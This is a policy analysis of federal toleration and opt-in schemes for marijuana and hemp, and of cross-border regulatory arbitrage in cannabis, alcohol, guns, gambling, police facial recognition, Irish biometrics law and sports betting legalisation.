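### What toleration costs

Tax is the easiest cost to measure. Section 280E of the federal tax code stops a business that sells Schedule I or II drugs illegally from deducting its ordinary expenses, although it can subtract the cost of its stock. Suppose a shop sells $1 million of marijuana that cost it $600,000, and spends $300,000 on rent and wages. An ordinary shop with the same $100,000 profit would owe $21,000 at the 21% corporate rate. The marijuana shop can't deduct its rent and wages, so it is taxed on $400,000 and owes $84,000. If its rent rose by $20,000, it would still owe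 $84,000, but its profit before tax would be only $80,000.

Banks risk money-laundering charges if they handle the proceeds of a federal crime. Treasury guidance from 2014 lets them serve marijuana businesses if they file regular reports on those businesses, but many banks prefer not to, and some shops have had to keep large amounts of cash. The House of Representatives repeatedly passed a bill to protect the banks, but it stalled in the Senate each time.

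The ban also hindered research. For about half a century, scientists with federal approval could get marijuana from only one American grower, the University of Mississippi. They could not test the products people were buying from shops, even though governments needed that evidence most.

States have no common product standards for marijuana. The Environmental Protection Agency approves pesticides crop by crop, and it approved none for marijuana because the crop was federally illegal, so each state drew up its own list of permitted pesticides. States also set their own rules on potency, testing and labels. A company that operates in ten states has to follow ten sets of rules, and a customer who moves to another state can't assume that a label means the same thing there.

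Licensed businesses also can't legally trade across state lines. Oregon has often grown far more marijuana than its residents can use, but a shop in Illinois can't buy the surplus. Each state has to produce its own supply, in some places under lamps in winter. The rule doesn't stop customers from carrying marijuana home to another state.

High taxes and closed state borders make it harder for national marijuana brands to grow, which people who fear a large industry may see as an advantage. But a shop that carefully checks its customers' ages pays the same punitive tax as one that doesn't. Under a legal opt-in, Congress could reserve bank access and normal taxation for businesses in states that met its conditions, which it can't do when the federal government merely tolerates state markets.

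### Medical marijuana gets an opt-in

In April 2026 the federal government created something close to a legal opt-in for medical marijuana. DEA's order *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026) moved marijuana to Schedule III from 28 April if it is in a medicine approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or is covered by a state medical licence.

A state-licensed business can now register with DEA as a grower, distributor or dispensary. DEA must accept the state licence as conclusive proof that state law authorises the business, and register it unless that would conflict with the public interest or a UN drug treaty. The federal registration can't be broader than the state licence. If the state suspends or revokes the licence, the registration is suspended automatically. State rules on labels, security and waste disposal largely replace the federal ones, and a patient's state certificate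 takes the place of a prescription.

The conditions are more binding than anything in the Cole memorandum. DEA can refuse or revoke a registration, and growers must store their crop where DEA staff can inspect it. They must also sell the crop to DEA at a nominal price and buy it back at the same price plus a fee, because the treaty requires a government agency to buy the harvest.

Section 280E does not apply to registered businesses, so if the shop in the example sold only medical marijuana, its tax bill would fall from $84,000 to $21,000. Approved researchers can also obtain marijuana from state licensees that hold a federal registration.

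States didn't have to pass new laws to benefit. A medical licensing law passed years earlier now has an effect in federal law that the state's legislators may never have considered, much as licensing casinos lifts the federal ban on shipping slot machines to those casinos.

The order is less secure than a statute, because a later attorney general could try to reverse it and a court could annul it. DEA skipped the usual public consultation and relied on a provision that lets the attorney general schedule a drug by order when a treaty requires the United States to control it. This use of the provision is unusual because the order loosened control. Nebraska and Indiana have asked the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order, arguing that it was procedurally improper and exceeds the department's powers under both the Act and the treaty (State AG Report's *State AGs Roll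 Challenge to Federal Marijuana Rescheduling*). Louisiana joined them and then withdrew (Ropes & Gray's *Clearing the Haze*, 2026). On 9 September the court refused to block the order while the case continues (Becker's Behavioral Health's *DC Circuit keeps marijuana Schedule III order intact amid legal challenge*).

### Where the rest of marijuana stands

Recreational marijuana is still in Schedule I, according to the law firm Taft's *DEA Reschedules FDA-Approved and State-Licensed Medical Marijuana to Schedule III*. A separate proceeding could move all marijuana to Schedule III. JURIST's *US reschedules medical cannabis to Schedule III, easing federal restrictions* reports that the Justice Department cancelled the Biden administration's hearing process and set a new one to begin on 29 June 2026.

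The judge paused the case on 29 September, after opponents asked to introduce the auditors' report on how agencies schedule drugs. In October he refused to reopen the hearing but allowed more written argument, according to NORML, a group that campaigns for legalisation (*Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing*, 2026). By 6 November the parties had filed their final briefs and were awaiting his decision (Angell, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*, 2026). His decision will be only a recommendation to DEA.

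Even if all marijuana moves to Schedule III, recreational shops will still be breaking federal law, and states will still have no power to make their sales legal under it. Schedule III drugs are legal only for medical and research use, so a shop that sells ketamine, a Schedule III drug, to any adult who walks in is committing a crime. The move would make research easier, and section 280E would no longer apply to recreational businesses.

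### Hemp gets an opt-in and then doesn't need one

Congress treated hemp differently, adopting default prohibition with local opt-in in the 2014 Farm Bill. The bill defined hemp as cannabis with no more than 0.3% delta-9 THC, the main form of THC, by dry weight. Universities and state agriculture departments could grow it for research, including research into marketing, but only where state law allowed.

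The 2018 Farm Bill removed hemp from the Controlled Substances Act. A state could take charge of regulating hemp farming by submitting a plan to the US Department of Agriculture that provided for testing crops, inspecting farms and destroying plants that contained too much THC. If a state had no plan, farmers could get a licence directly from the department unless the state banned the crop, so hemp farming was now allowed by default. States also couldn't stop lawfully grown hemp from passing through.

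The federal conditions applied to plants in the field and barely covered the products people could make from them. Because the 0.3% limit was a percentage of weight, it allowed far more THC in a heavy sweet than in the small amount of flower that somebody smokes. A 5-gram gummy could contain about 15 milligrams of delta-9 THC, more than the 10 milligrams that Colorado counts as one serving of a marijuana edible. Some manufacturers converted CBD, a non-intoxicating compound in hemp, into other forms of THC that the limit didn't cover.

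These products spread through gas stations, convenience stores and smoke shops across the country, according to Cannabis Business Times' *US Senators Finalize Plan to Rescue Hemp Products From Ban* (2026). Many of those shops were in states that had never legalised marijuana. The DEA argued that some synthetic products fell outside the 2018 law, but several federal courts disagreed. Senator Jeff Merkley's press release *Following Republican Hemp Ban, Wyden, Merkley Reintroduce Bill* blames the FDA for repeatedly failing to regulate the products.

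In November 2025 Congress narrowed the definition of hemp in a government funding law. Mitch McConnell, the Kentucky senator who had championed hemp in 2014 and 2018, supported the change. The new definition counts all forms of THC, excludes cannabinoids (the family of compounds that includes THC and CBD) that the plant can't produce naturally, and limits finished products to 0.4 milligrams of THC per container. The 5-gram gummy would contain more than 35 times that amount.

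The whole change was due on 12 November 2026. On 2 September, President Trump signed a law that postponed most of it to 11 December (Hasse, *Trump Just Delayed the Hemp Ban*, 2026). The ban on unnatural cannabinoids still took effect in November, according to NORML's *Federal Ban on Non-Organic Hemp Cannabinoids Takes Effect* (2026).

| Product | Can a state make it lawful under federal law? | Main federal conditions |
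|---|---|---|
| Recreational marijuana | No, federal authorities only tolerate it | None that bind a state |
| Medical marijuana since April 2026 | Yes, by licensing businesses that then register with DEA | Medical use only; DEA can inspect crops and refuse or revoke registration |
| Hemp under the 2014 Farm Bill | Yes, by allowing it in state law | Research by universities and state agriculture departments; a THC limit |
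| Hemp under the 2018 Farm Bill | It didn't need to, because hemp was legal by default | Crop testing and farm inspections; very little on finished products |
| Hemp products above 0.4 mg of THC from 11 December 2026 | No, unless Congress changes the law first | The ban makes no exception for states that regulate them |

If the ban takes effect and states such as Minnesota keep licensing hemp drinks, those drinks will be in the same position as recreational marijuana. That could be harder on hemp sellers than it was on marijuana shops, because some hemp sellers are large national companies. Target is licensed to sell THC drinks and other low-potency products at all 72 of its Minnesota stores, according to Marijuana Moment's *States Could Opt Out Of Federal Hemp THC Product Ban*. A chain with shareholders and ordinary bank loans seems less likely than a local dispensary to rely on the federal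 government not enforcing the ban.

### A bill to let states choose on hemp

In April 2026 three senators introduced the Hemp Safety Enforcement Act, which would let states lift the coming ban. The ban would still apply wherever a state did nothing, so the bill is a default prohibition with local opt-in, although its sponsors call it an opt-out from federal law.

To opt in, a state's agriculture department would consult the governor and the state's chief law enforcement officer, then notify the US secretary of agriculture. The state would have to set a minimum age for buyers and keep the ban on synthetic cannabinoids, according to Senator Amy Klobuchar's *Klobuchar, Paul Introduce the Hemp Safety Enforcement Act*. States that had opted in couldn't block hemp products from moving between them.

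The main argument for the bill is that about half the states already have their own rules, such as age limits and caps on serving size, and a national ban would eliminate those rules along with the unregulated products. Hemp lawyer Rod Kight adds, in Cannabusiness Law's *New Senate Hemp Bill Would Let States Choose Their Own Path*, that a sudden ban hurts small firms most, because large ones can relocate or change their business.

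The conditions are weak, though. The bill doesn't specify what the minimum age must be, so a state could apparently choose 16. The secretary would receive a notice rather than a plan to approve, so the department would have less control than the 2018 law gave it over hemp farms. Kight, who supports the bill, accepts that it leaves open how products would travel through states that keep the ban. A truck from Kentucky to Minnesota must cross at least two other states, and if either could seize the load, the freedom to trade between Kentucky and Minnesota would be of little use.

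Klobuchar has since taken a different approach, introducing the Hemp Guardrails Act with Senator Tim Sheehy on 17 November. The act would replace the ban with "a comprehensive federal regulatory framework" (Sheehy (2026), in *Sheehy, Klobuchar Introduce Bipartisan Hemp Guardrails Act*). By 4 December the two senators had substantially rewritten it, hoping to attach it to a funding bill before the deadline (Angell (2026), in *Bipartisan Senators Revise Hemp Bill With New Regulations*). Two Republican senators have said they won't support any funding bill that reverses the ban (Angell (2026), in *GOP Senators Say They'll Try To Block Any Government Funding Bill*).

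Merkley's bill falls in between. It would set a national minimum age of 21, but its limit on THC per serving would apply only in states that hadn't set their own. A state that did nothing would therefore get a regulated market instead of a ban.

### Proposals for marijuana

Legal scholars suggested a formal marijuana opt-in long before the April order. In *Cooperative Federalism and Marijuana Regulation* (2015), Erwin Chemerinsky, Jolene Forman, Allen Hopper and Sam Kamin proposed letting a state replace the marijuana provisions of the Controlled Substances Act with its own law if it met federal criteria, which could come from the Cole memorandum's priorities. The full federal ban would continue in every other state. They took the idea from environmental statutes such as the Clean Air Act, under which states run their own programmes and the federal government can step in if a programme falls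 short.

In *Cooperative Enforcement Agreements and Policy Waivers* (2013), drug policy researcher Mark Kleiman suggested that Congress let the executive branch grant individual states waivers from parts of the ban, as it had let states depart from federal welfare rules to try out reforms. A waiver could depend on how well the state prevented exports, and the federal government could decline to renew it.

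Senators Cory Gardner and Elizabeth Warren introduced the STATES Act in 2018, but Congress didn't pass it. The bill would have lifted most of the federal marijuana ban for anyone who complied with state law, without requiring any approval. A few national rules would have remained, including a ban on recreational sales to people under 21. It also stated that money from sales allowed under the bill was not the proceeds of a crime, which would have reassured banks.

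These proposals differ mainly in how much they rely on states to regulate well. The STATES Act would give a state that regulates marijuana badly the same benefits as one that regulates it carefully. Requiring federal approval would avoid that, but an attorney general who disliked marijuana could reject every application. A deadline for decisions and a right to appeal would reduce that risk.

Supporters of full legalisation object that any opt-in leaves people in states that don't opt in exposed to federal prosecution for what is an ordinary business elsewhere. Opponents of legalisation worry that neighbouring states would have to deal with a larger and better-financed industry across the border. Nebraska's lawsuits suggest that this worry is real, but both objections also apply to the current arrangement.

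The UN drug conventions are a further obstacle. The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 requires countries to limit cannabis to medical and scientific purposes, and DEA gives this as a reason for restricting its April order to medical marijuana. While federal law bans recreational use, the United States can say that it complies with the treaty, even if it rarely enforces the ban. The treaty's monitoring board has never accepted that argument, and a formal opt-in would make it harder to defend. Canada and Uruguay legalised recreational use anyway and have faced little more than criticism. A country can also leave the treaty and rejoin with a reservation, as Bolivia did to allow coca leaf chewing.

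It is also unclear what would happen if a state opted in and then broke the conditions. The federal government could bring back its ban, but it couldn't make the state's police enforce it, and closing thousands of shops with its own agents would be impractical. Its main leverage would be control over benefits that tolerated businesses lack, such as normal tax treatment, bank accounts and customers in other states. It may soon give up part of that leverage, because if all marijuana moves to Schedule III, recreational businesses will get the tax relief without their states having to meet any conditions.

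## Regulatory arbitrage: when permission in one place undoes a ban in another

Very little stops an Idaho resident from driving to Oregon, buying an ounce of cannabis and driving home. An activity's effects can get out of the place that permitted it in three ways:

- Travel: people go to the permissive place and do there what they can't do at home.
- Shipment: somebody in the permissive place sends goods or services to customers elsewhere.
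- Request: an authority in the permissive place does the forbidden act for an authority that may not do it itself.

Travel, shipments and requests each need a different remedy. A state can't stop its residents from leaving, and it can rarely search them all when they return. But the shop meets its customers in person, so the permissive place can limit what the shop sells to visitors. With a shipment, the seller never meets the buyer, but a carrier or payment company is usually involved, and the law can bind that company. With a request, nobody travels and nothing is shipped. One police force asks another, which has permission, to run a search, so the force that asked hasn't run one itself. Only a rule about asking, or about using the answer, will prevent this.

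### Cannabis shoppers on Washington's borders

Shops in Washington State began selling recreational cannabis in July 2014. Most people expected shops in Oregon to follow in late 2016, but in July 2015 Oregon's governor signed a law that let about 400 existing medical dispensaries sell to all adults from 1 October. Hansen, Miller and Weber (2017) used the early date in *Federalism, Partial Prohibition, and Cross-Border Sales* to measure how many of Washington's customers had been coming from Oregon. If people had been crossing the Columbia River to shop, sales on the Washington side should have dropped as soon as Oregonians could buy at home.

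Washington tracks every gram of legal cannabis from the plant to the shop counter, so the three economists had records of every sale, though they left out some shops with irregular reports. They added up sales by week, then fitted one straight line to the weeks before 1 October and another to the weeks after. The gap between the two lines at that date is the estimated effect. Something else might have changed across Washington in the same week, so they also measured the gap for shops in the state's interior and subtracted it. Economists call this method differences-in-discontinuities.

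The weight of cannabis sold by Washington shops along the Oregon border fell by 36%, and the number of sales fell by 28%. Sales of about a gram hardly changed, while sales of more than 6 grams fell by 58%, so many of the lost customers had probably been stocking up to take cannabis home rather than smoking it in Washington. Sales at shops more than about 20 miles from a border crossing showed almost no change.

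The study's first draft put the fall at 41%. A University of Oregon press release from that time, *Oregon's legalization quickly cut Washington border pot sales*, describes a fall of this size within three days. The 2020 revision's estimate is lower, probably because it uses weekly totals and subtracts any change inland. Leaving out the first week, when some shoppers may not yet have changed their habits, brings the revised estimate to 41% as well. The estimates are close enough that it matters little which one is used.

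The total amount of cannabis leaving Washington is harder to estimate. Shops along the Oregon border made only 9.9% of the state's sales by weight, so a 36% fall there equals about 3.6% of statewide sales. Hansen and colleagues estimate that out-of-state shoppers bought between 8.1% and 11.5% of all cannabis sold in Washington just before Oregon's market opened. (The paper's first draft estimated 11.9%, falling to 7.5% afterwards.) Even at the lower figure of 8.1%, more than half of these purchases must have been made by shoppers crossing other borders, mainly Idaho's, where no sudden change in the law allowed a similar test.

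The economists used Google reviews to estimate where customers at those borders lived. They took each shop's ten most recent reviewers and assumed that each lived where most of the other places they had reviewed were. By this measure, 38% of reviewers at shops near Idaho lived outside Washington. The method is rough, because people who are breaking the law at home may prefer not to write about it. But sales records also suggest that many customers came from out of state. Shops along the Idaho border sold almost three times as much cannabis per local resident as those along the Oregon border, though local use was only about 20% higher.

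They also estimated how often people living within 90 minutes' drive of a shop in another state visited, compared with locals.

| Shoppers | Cannabis law at home | Visits compared with locals |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho residents near Washington | Illegal for all purposes | 73% |
| Idaho residents near Oregon | Illegal for all purposes | 53% |
| People in the states around Massachusetts | No recreational sales; mostly narrow medical programmes | 44% |
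| Oregon residents near Washington, before October 2015 | Easy medical access | 18% |

Oregonians could already get cannabis fairly easily, so fewer of them made the trip. In northern Idaho, which had the strictest law of the four, people near the border had almost three-quarters as much access as Washington residents.

Searching cars at random would not have helped much. According to the University of Oregon, police would have found cannabis from the shops in 0.47% of stops between Oregon and two Washington counties across the river, and in at most 4% of stops on the Idaho border.

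### Arrests in neighbouring counties

Hao and Cowan (2017), in *The Cross-Border Spillover Effects of Recreational Marijuana Legalization*, used arrest records from 2009 to 2014 to study eight states next to Colorado or Washington. They compared the 45 counties that border either one with the other 395 counties in the eight states. After Colorado and Washington legalised recreational marijuana, arrests for possessing marijuana rose by roughly 30% in the border counties relative to the rest. The whole increase was among adults. They found no evidence of a change in arrests for selling or growing marijuana, for driving under the influence, or for possessing opium or cocaine.

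More arrests could mean more marijuana or more policing, so arrest counts don't measure how much more marijuana people were using. Hansen and colleagues point out that the increase began before the legal shops opened in 2014, which suggests that police near the border had started looking harder. Hao and Cowan accept that police behaviour may explain part of it. Either way, the arrests burdened the neighbours, since each one takes up police and court time and gives somebody a criminal record.

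### Infant deaths in dry counties

Research on alcohol gets closer to measuring harm. When national Prohibition ended in 1933, many American counties stayed dry beside neighbours that allowed sales. In *Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (2021), David Jacks, Krishna Pendakur and Hitoshi Shigeoka compared infant death rates in these counties up to 1939. Repeal was associated with a 4.0% rise in counties that went wet, probably because more women drank during pregnancy, and a 4.7% rise in dry counties with a wet neighbour. Together, these estimates imply roughly 27,000 additional infant deaths nationwide.

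The two percentages are too close to conclude that dry counties did worse, but their bans don't seem to have protected infants once a neighbour allowed sales. Counties did not choose their status at random, and wet and dry areas may have differed during the Depression in other ways that affected infant health. Still, the study is more relevant to local opt-in than the cannabis studies are, because it measures deaths among people whose own county had voted to keep the ban.

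A stricter law can increase harm when people travel to avoid it. Hao and Cowan cite research by Michael Lovenheim and Joel Slemrod (2010) on states that raised their minimum drinking age. The change led to more fatal accidents among 18- and 19-year-olds who lived within 25 miles of a place with a lower age, presumably because they drove there to drink and then drove home.

### Harm or displaced illegal trade?

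Suppose an Oregonian bought 7 grams of cannabis at a Washington shop in 2015 and took it home. If she would otherwise have bought the same amount from a dealer in Portland, her purchase didn't increase the amount of cannabis in Oregon, and the dealer lost a sale. If she would otherwise have bought none, her purchase added 7 grams. Washington's sales figures would be the same in both cases.

Benjamin Hansen said when the first draft came out that people seemed to prefer legal shops to the black market, which suggests that legal sales replaced many illegal ones. If so, one might expect fewer arrests for dealing in the border counties, but Hao and Cowan found no such fall. They also note that a dealer can buy cheaply in a legal shop and resell at home, so the two effects on arrests could cancel out.

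Cannabis is illegal in the Netherlands, but the government tolerates its sale in coffee shops. In 2012 it made coffee shops in the southern provinces turn away people who lived abroad. Marianne van Ooyen-Houben and colleagues, in *Tightening the Dutch Coffee Shop Policy* (2016), found that the number of foreign buyers quickly fell, while illegal street dealing grew. At least some of the cross-border trade had therefore been replacing illegal trade. In its first two years of legal sales, Colorado limited visitors to a quarter of an ounce per purchase, a quarter of what residents could buy. Such a limit makes it harder for visitors to stock up but doesn't send all of them to illegal dealers.

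How much displacement matters also depends on the purpose of the ban. A state that bans cannabis mainly to deprive gangs of income may be glad if its residents shop across the border, but a change of supplier doesn't help if the aim is for residents to use less of it.

### Guns, liquor and online bets

Shipments can do harm much further away than shopping trips. The United States let its federal ban on assault weapons expire in 2004, but California kept its own ban, while Texas, Arizona and New Mexico had none. In *Cross-Border Spillover* (2013), Arindrajit Dube, Oeindrila Dube and Omar García-Ponce found that after the federal ban expired, homicides increased more in Mexican municipalities near those three states than in those near California. The comparison is persuasive because all these places are on the same national border, though drug violence in Mexico was also changing fast at the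 time.

A central authority can ban shipments of a product and still let local governments permit it. In 1913 Congress passed the Webb–Kenyon Act, which prohibited shipping liquor into a state for use in breach of that state's law. Merchants in states that allowed liquor could still sell it to local customers. The later ban on shipping slot machines works the same way. Such laws are effective against railways and parcel companies, which could lose their licences, but much less effective against people smuggling goods by car.

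An online service has no parcel to stop, so Congress restricted payments to gambling sites instead. The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006 forbids gambling businesses to accept payments for online bets that are illegal where the customer places them, and requires banks and card networks to have procedures for blocking such payments. Banks with American customers have to follow American law even when the gambling site is in a permissive country and can ignore it. Blocking payments doesn't work if the service is free or the customer can pay in a way that banks can't detect.

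### Police who ask a neighbouring force

San Francisco became the first American city to ban police facial recognition in 2019. In 2021 The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* examined 17 such bans. In six cities, officials said police could still get facial recognition results from others. Pittsburgh's ordinance, for example, does not apply to technology run by another government body. In Easthampton, Massachusetts, police could accept a match from another agency but not from a business. The police chief in nearby Northampton thought both were allowed. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union disagreed, because the city's ban covered any use of staff time on facial recognition.

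Police may get the results of a face search without asking for one. In a case that became public in September 2020, San Francisco police circulated a photograph of a man suspected of firing a gun and asked other agencies to help identify him. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a partnership of federal, state and local agencies, ran the photograph through its facial recognition software and sent back a name. Its director told The Markup that it did this for every identification request it received. City officials said the ban prevented police from using the name, and the police replied that several officers had already recognised the man. A police spokesman said the department would not be able to use such identifications in future.

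The Washington Post nevertheless reported in 2024 that San Francisco police had outsourced at least five searches, some to the same centre and others to police in neighbouring Daly City. Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others to do*, which summarises the investigation, reports that none of the searches succeeded. Police in Austin, Texas, recorded 13 requests to a neighbouring force, some of which led to arrests. An officer in the suburb of Leander ran several searches through his department's Clearview AI account and emailed most of the results.

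Austin had a broad rule that barred city employees from using facial recognition or "information obtained" from it, with certain exceptions. Its officers requested searches anyway, and the city said it had been unaware of the complaint. Eighteen requests in two large cities is a small number, but it includes only those that journalists could find in records. The Markup describes arrest reports in Miami that mentioned only "investigative means", and prosecutors in many places don't have to tell defendants that software identified them, so the person with the best reason to challenge a search may never find out about it.

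A city that wants to close this route therefore has to forbid police both to request searches and to use the results, and require them to record where each identification came from. Unsolicited matches from other agencies are harder to handle. Banning their use could force officers to ignore the name of a murderer, but allowing it without limits would let police prompt a search by circulating a bulletin with a photograph, without explicitly asking for one. One compromise would be to let officers follow up an unsolicited match only if they record it and disclose it to the defence.

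Displacement is a weaker excuse here than for cannabis. A police department that obeyed its ban would not have run these searches some other way, so each request probably leads to a search that would not otherwise have happened.

### Ireland's 2026 law on police biometrics

A similar worry has arisen between countries. On 16 July 2026 Ireland's president, Catherine Connolly, signed a law on biometric analysis by the national police, the Garda Síochána (President of Ireland, *Connolly signs the Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) (Amendment) Bill 2025*, 2026). The law covers only recorded material and expressly excludes real-time analysis, so it does not lift the AI Act's ban on live facial recognition. Its provisions take effect when the justice minister makes an order.

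The original bill allowed analysis for three purposes: serious offences, state security and missing persons. A serious offence meant an arrestable one, which can carry at least five years in prison. After the lower house of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, passed the bill in May, the government added a fourth purpose in the upper house, cooperation with other law enforcement agencies. The *Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) (Amendment) Act 2026* (Oireachtas, 2026) defines these agencies as police forces or similar authorities anywhere outside Ireland, and allows analysis in these cases for any criminal offence.

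*Ireland's Biometric Laundromat* (2026), an article in The Gist, a newsletter critical of the Irish law, argues that the law creates a loophole for the whole EU. Under Article 26(10) of the AI Act, police who search recordings for a person must ask a judge or an independent authority for approval, beforehand or within 48 hours. A force in another member state could avoid this by sending its footage to Dublin, because it would not run the search itself and the Irish law doesn't require gardaí (Irish police) to ask a judge first. The article warns of what the law could permit, but names no force that has used the loophole.

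The minister, Jim O'Callaghan, defends the law by distinguishing analysis from identification. Biometric Update's *Irish regulators clash over legal terms in bill on police use* reports his view that identification checks biometric information against a database, whereas analysis filters or sorts material to speed up an investigation. For example, if gardaí had hundreds of hours of video from the streets around a stabbing, software could find every clip showing the same unknown man, so an officer would not have to watch all the footage. O'Callaghan also said that the AI Act applies directly in Ireland whatever the Irish parliament does, though he did not offer this as a defence of the clause on foreign forces. That clause also has a legitimate use, since traffickers and their victims cross borders.

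O'Callaghan's distinction does not match the EU's definition. The AI Act defines biometric identification as comparing a person's data with that of individuals in a database. The Irish law refers to "named individuals", which excludes comparisons between two unknown faces. The Gist's *Humpty Dumpty's Wall of Biometric Bamboozlement* quotes O'Callaghan saying that analysis works out whether the same person appears on two screens, and replies that this is already identification under EU law. Costello and Cronin make the same point about names in *Garda AI bill lacks legal clarity and threatens fundamental rights*, and object that the law never defines its power to "localise" a known person. The EU definition does not require the faces to have names, so the critics have the better reading if a collection of faces taken from video counts as a database.

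But Ireland may not be bound by the rule it is accused of evading. It has a special position under the EU treaties on policing and criminal justice. Under Recital 40 of the AI Act, Article 26(10) does not bind Ireland in areas of police cooperation where it has stayed outside the underlying EU rules. This weakens the claim that Ireland is breaking the Act, but it makes arbitrage a greater concern, because a member state with lighter duties is where another police force would send its footage.

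Other forces have little incentive for regulatory arbitrage yet, unless their country's law already requires a judge's approval. The Act's duties for these systems do not start until December 2027, and even then Article 26(10) will not require approval for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence.

The Irish statute also contains limits that are missing from the loophole argument. Gardaí may use only material obtained "in the course of the relevant investigation concerned". On a strict reading, there must be a Garda investigation, so a foreign force could not just send footage for analysis. On a looser one, footage that arrives as part of a joint inquiry would qualify. The law excludes comparison with a database of named people, so a foreign force could ask gardaí to find a known suspect in video, but not to identify a stranger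 by searching such a database. A member of Garda staff must review the results, and the police commissioner must keep a written list of every use and its circumstances. But the law presumes that an analysis is necessary and proportionate if it follows the statute and the code of practice, which makes it harder to challenge.

The code of practice, which both houses of parliament must approve, could settle much of this. It could require a foreign force to certify that it could lawfully have run the same search at home. The European Investigation Order, a 2014 EU scheme for gathering evidence in other member states, already has a rule like this. An authority may request only measures that it could have ordered in a similar domestic case. Ireland did not join the scheme when the EU adopted it.

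### What limits leakage

Distance reduces leakage, but how much depends on what people can get at home. The effect of Oregon's opening faded within about 20 miles of the border, but Oregonians had other sources, while Idaho's residents had no legal source. In 2016 a dispensary opened in Huntington, an Oregon town of 440 people about 84 miles from Boise, Idaho's largest city, and Hansen and colleagues report that the town's shops became the most popular in Oregon. A central authority could keep outlets away from borders, but the distance would have to be very large where the neighbour has a strict ban and a large city.

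Transport costs deter cross-border buying less when the goods are light and keep well. A shopper who buys an ounce of cannabis at a time needs far fewer trips than one who buys a gram, so limits on purchase size can help deter it. Heavy or perishable goods stay closer to the place that permits them. A river with few bridges also makes cross-border buying harder, and the Columbia has only ten road crossings along roughly 300 miles of the Washington-Oregon border.

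Leander is half an hour's drive from Austin, but distance mattered little to the police requests because the results came by email and could as easily have come from another continent. The only obstacles were rules on asking for searches and using their results, and Austin's rules had little effect while nobody checked whether police followed them.

Online AI services are in much the same position, because a customer can reach a provider in another state as quickly as a local one. Laws that make pornography sites check visitors' ages give an idea of what to expect. In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, David Lang and colleagues (2025) studied Google searches in American states that had passed such laws. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by about half, while searches for the largest one that didn't comply rose by nearly half. Searches for VPNs, which can disguise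 a user's location, rose by about a quarter. Search data don't show how many people visited the sites, but many people evidently looked for a way around the checks.

A state that bans an online AI service can require providers to check where customers are and how they pay, but some customers will get past those checks. It has a better chance of controlling how hospitals, employers and police forces in its territory use the output, because they have addresses, keep records and can be taken to court.

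## Do states compete to permit?

When people cross a border to do something their home state bans, the neighbouring state collects the tax and the home state suffers some of the harm. The home state's legislature can accept that, try to stop the trade, or permit the activity too. Critics of local opt-in expect most legislatures to permit it eventually because other states already have.

### How a race to the bottom works

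The US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis described such a race in 1933. States had relaxed their company laws one after another to attract incorporation fees, and he called this a race "not of diligence but of laxity". The argument rests on four premises:

- The activity can move, so a business or customer facing a ban in one state can go to another.
- The state that permits the activity gains something, such as tax revenue or jobs.
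- Other states bear part of the harm.
- No central rule limits what a state may permit or makes it pay for harm elsewhere.

Suppose East and West both ban an industry that would bring in $100 million a year in taxes and wages. It would also do $120 million of harm a year, half of it in each state, wherever the industry was based. If only one state permits the industry, that state gets the whole $100 million, but if both do, they get $50 million each. The table shows what each state gains or loses in a year, in millions of dollars.

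| | West bans | West permits |
|---|---|---|
| East bans | East 0, West 0 | East −60, West +40 |
| East permits | East +40, West −60 | East −10, West −10 |

If both states start with a ban, East can gain $40 million a year by lifting its own. West then loses $60 million a year, but can cut that loss to $10 million by permitting the industry too. Both states are now worse off than they were with the bans, but neither wants to restore its ban alone, because its loss would rise to $60 million. They need an agreement or a central authority to restore both bans.

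The race depends on harm crossing the border. If all $120 million of harm fell on the state that permitted the industry, East would lose $20 million by going first, so it wouldn't. Richard Revesz, a law professor, made this objection to the race-to-the-bottom argument about pollution in *Rehabilitating Interstate Competition* (1992). If a state attracts a factory by allowing more smoke, its residents breathe that smoke, so competition alone doesn't give the state a reason to set a lower standard than they want. He added that if a central rule stops states from competing over pollution, they may compete over something else, such as taxes.

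A central authority could also stop the race by making East compensate West. East would then have no reason to lift its ban, because it would gain $40 million but owe $60 million if it did.

The same sequence of legalisations can happen without a race to the bottom. If the industry brought in $150 million instead of $100 million, each state would be $15 million better off with both permitting it than with neither. East would legalise and West would follow in either case, so an observer can't identify a race to the bottom without knowing whether the states would have preferred a joint ban. Legislatures rarely say whether they would.

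### When the strict rule spreads instead

Competition can also make rules stricter. David Vogel, a political scientist, called this the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995), after the state's limits on car exhaust. Federal law let California write its own limits and later allowed other states to copy them, but it stops those states from writing their own. Carmakers could not give up California's buyers, so they designed cleaner cars for that market. They then had less reason to oppose the same limits elsewhere, and more than a dozen states adopted them.

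Anu Bradford set out the conditions more fully in *The Brussels Effect* (2020), which is about EU rules that companies follow worldwide. The market has to be too large to abandon, and making a separate product for it has to cost more than applying its rule everywhere. The rule also has to apply based on where the customer is. Moving its office to East may free a company from rules that cover only what companies do inside West's borders, but not from rules on what they sell to West's residents.

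### Sports betting after 2018

Sports betting is a good test of whether states compete to permit, because dozens of American states faced the same choice at the same time. Nevada was the only state with full legal sports betting until the Supreme Court decided Murphy v. NCAA in May 2018. After the decision, each state's own ban stayed in force until its legislature or voters lifted it.

Eight states had legal sports betting by the end of 2018, about 30 by the end of 2021 and 39 by December 2025, when Missouri's first sportsbooks opened. State lotteries, which started in New Hampshire in 1964, took about 25 years to reach 30 states.

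Neighbours seem to have mattered in both cases. Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry found in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations* (1990) that a state was more likely to start a lottery if more of its neighbours already had one, and if its finances were in poor shape. New York's decision to allow online sports betting fits that pattern. Its governor, Andrew Cuomo, had resisted it but came out in favour in January 2021, when the pandemic had left the state with a large budget deficit. By then New Yorkers had been crossing into New Jersey to bet for more than two years, some stopping just past the George Washington Bridge to do it on their phones.

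New York collects about $1 billion a year from online sports betting, more than any other state. That is less than 1% of what the state spends, so the revenue alone hardly explains the speed of legalization. Betting companies also pushed for it. The two largest, DraftKings and FanDuel, paid for a campaign of more than $40 million in Missouri, where voters approved sports betting in 2024 by fewer than 3,000 votes out of nearly three million.

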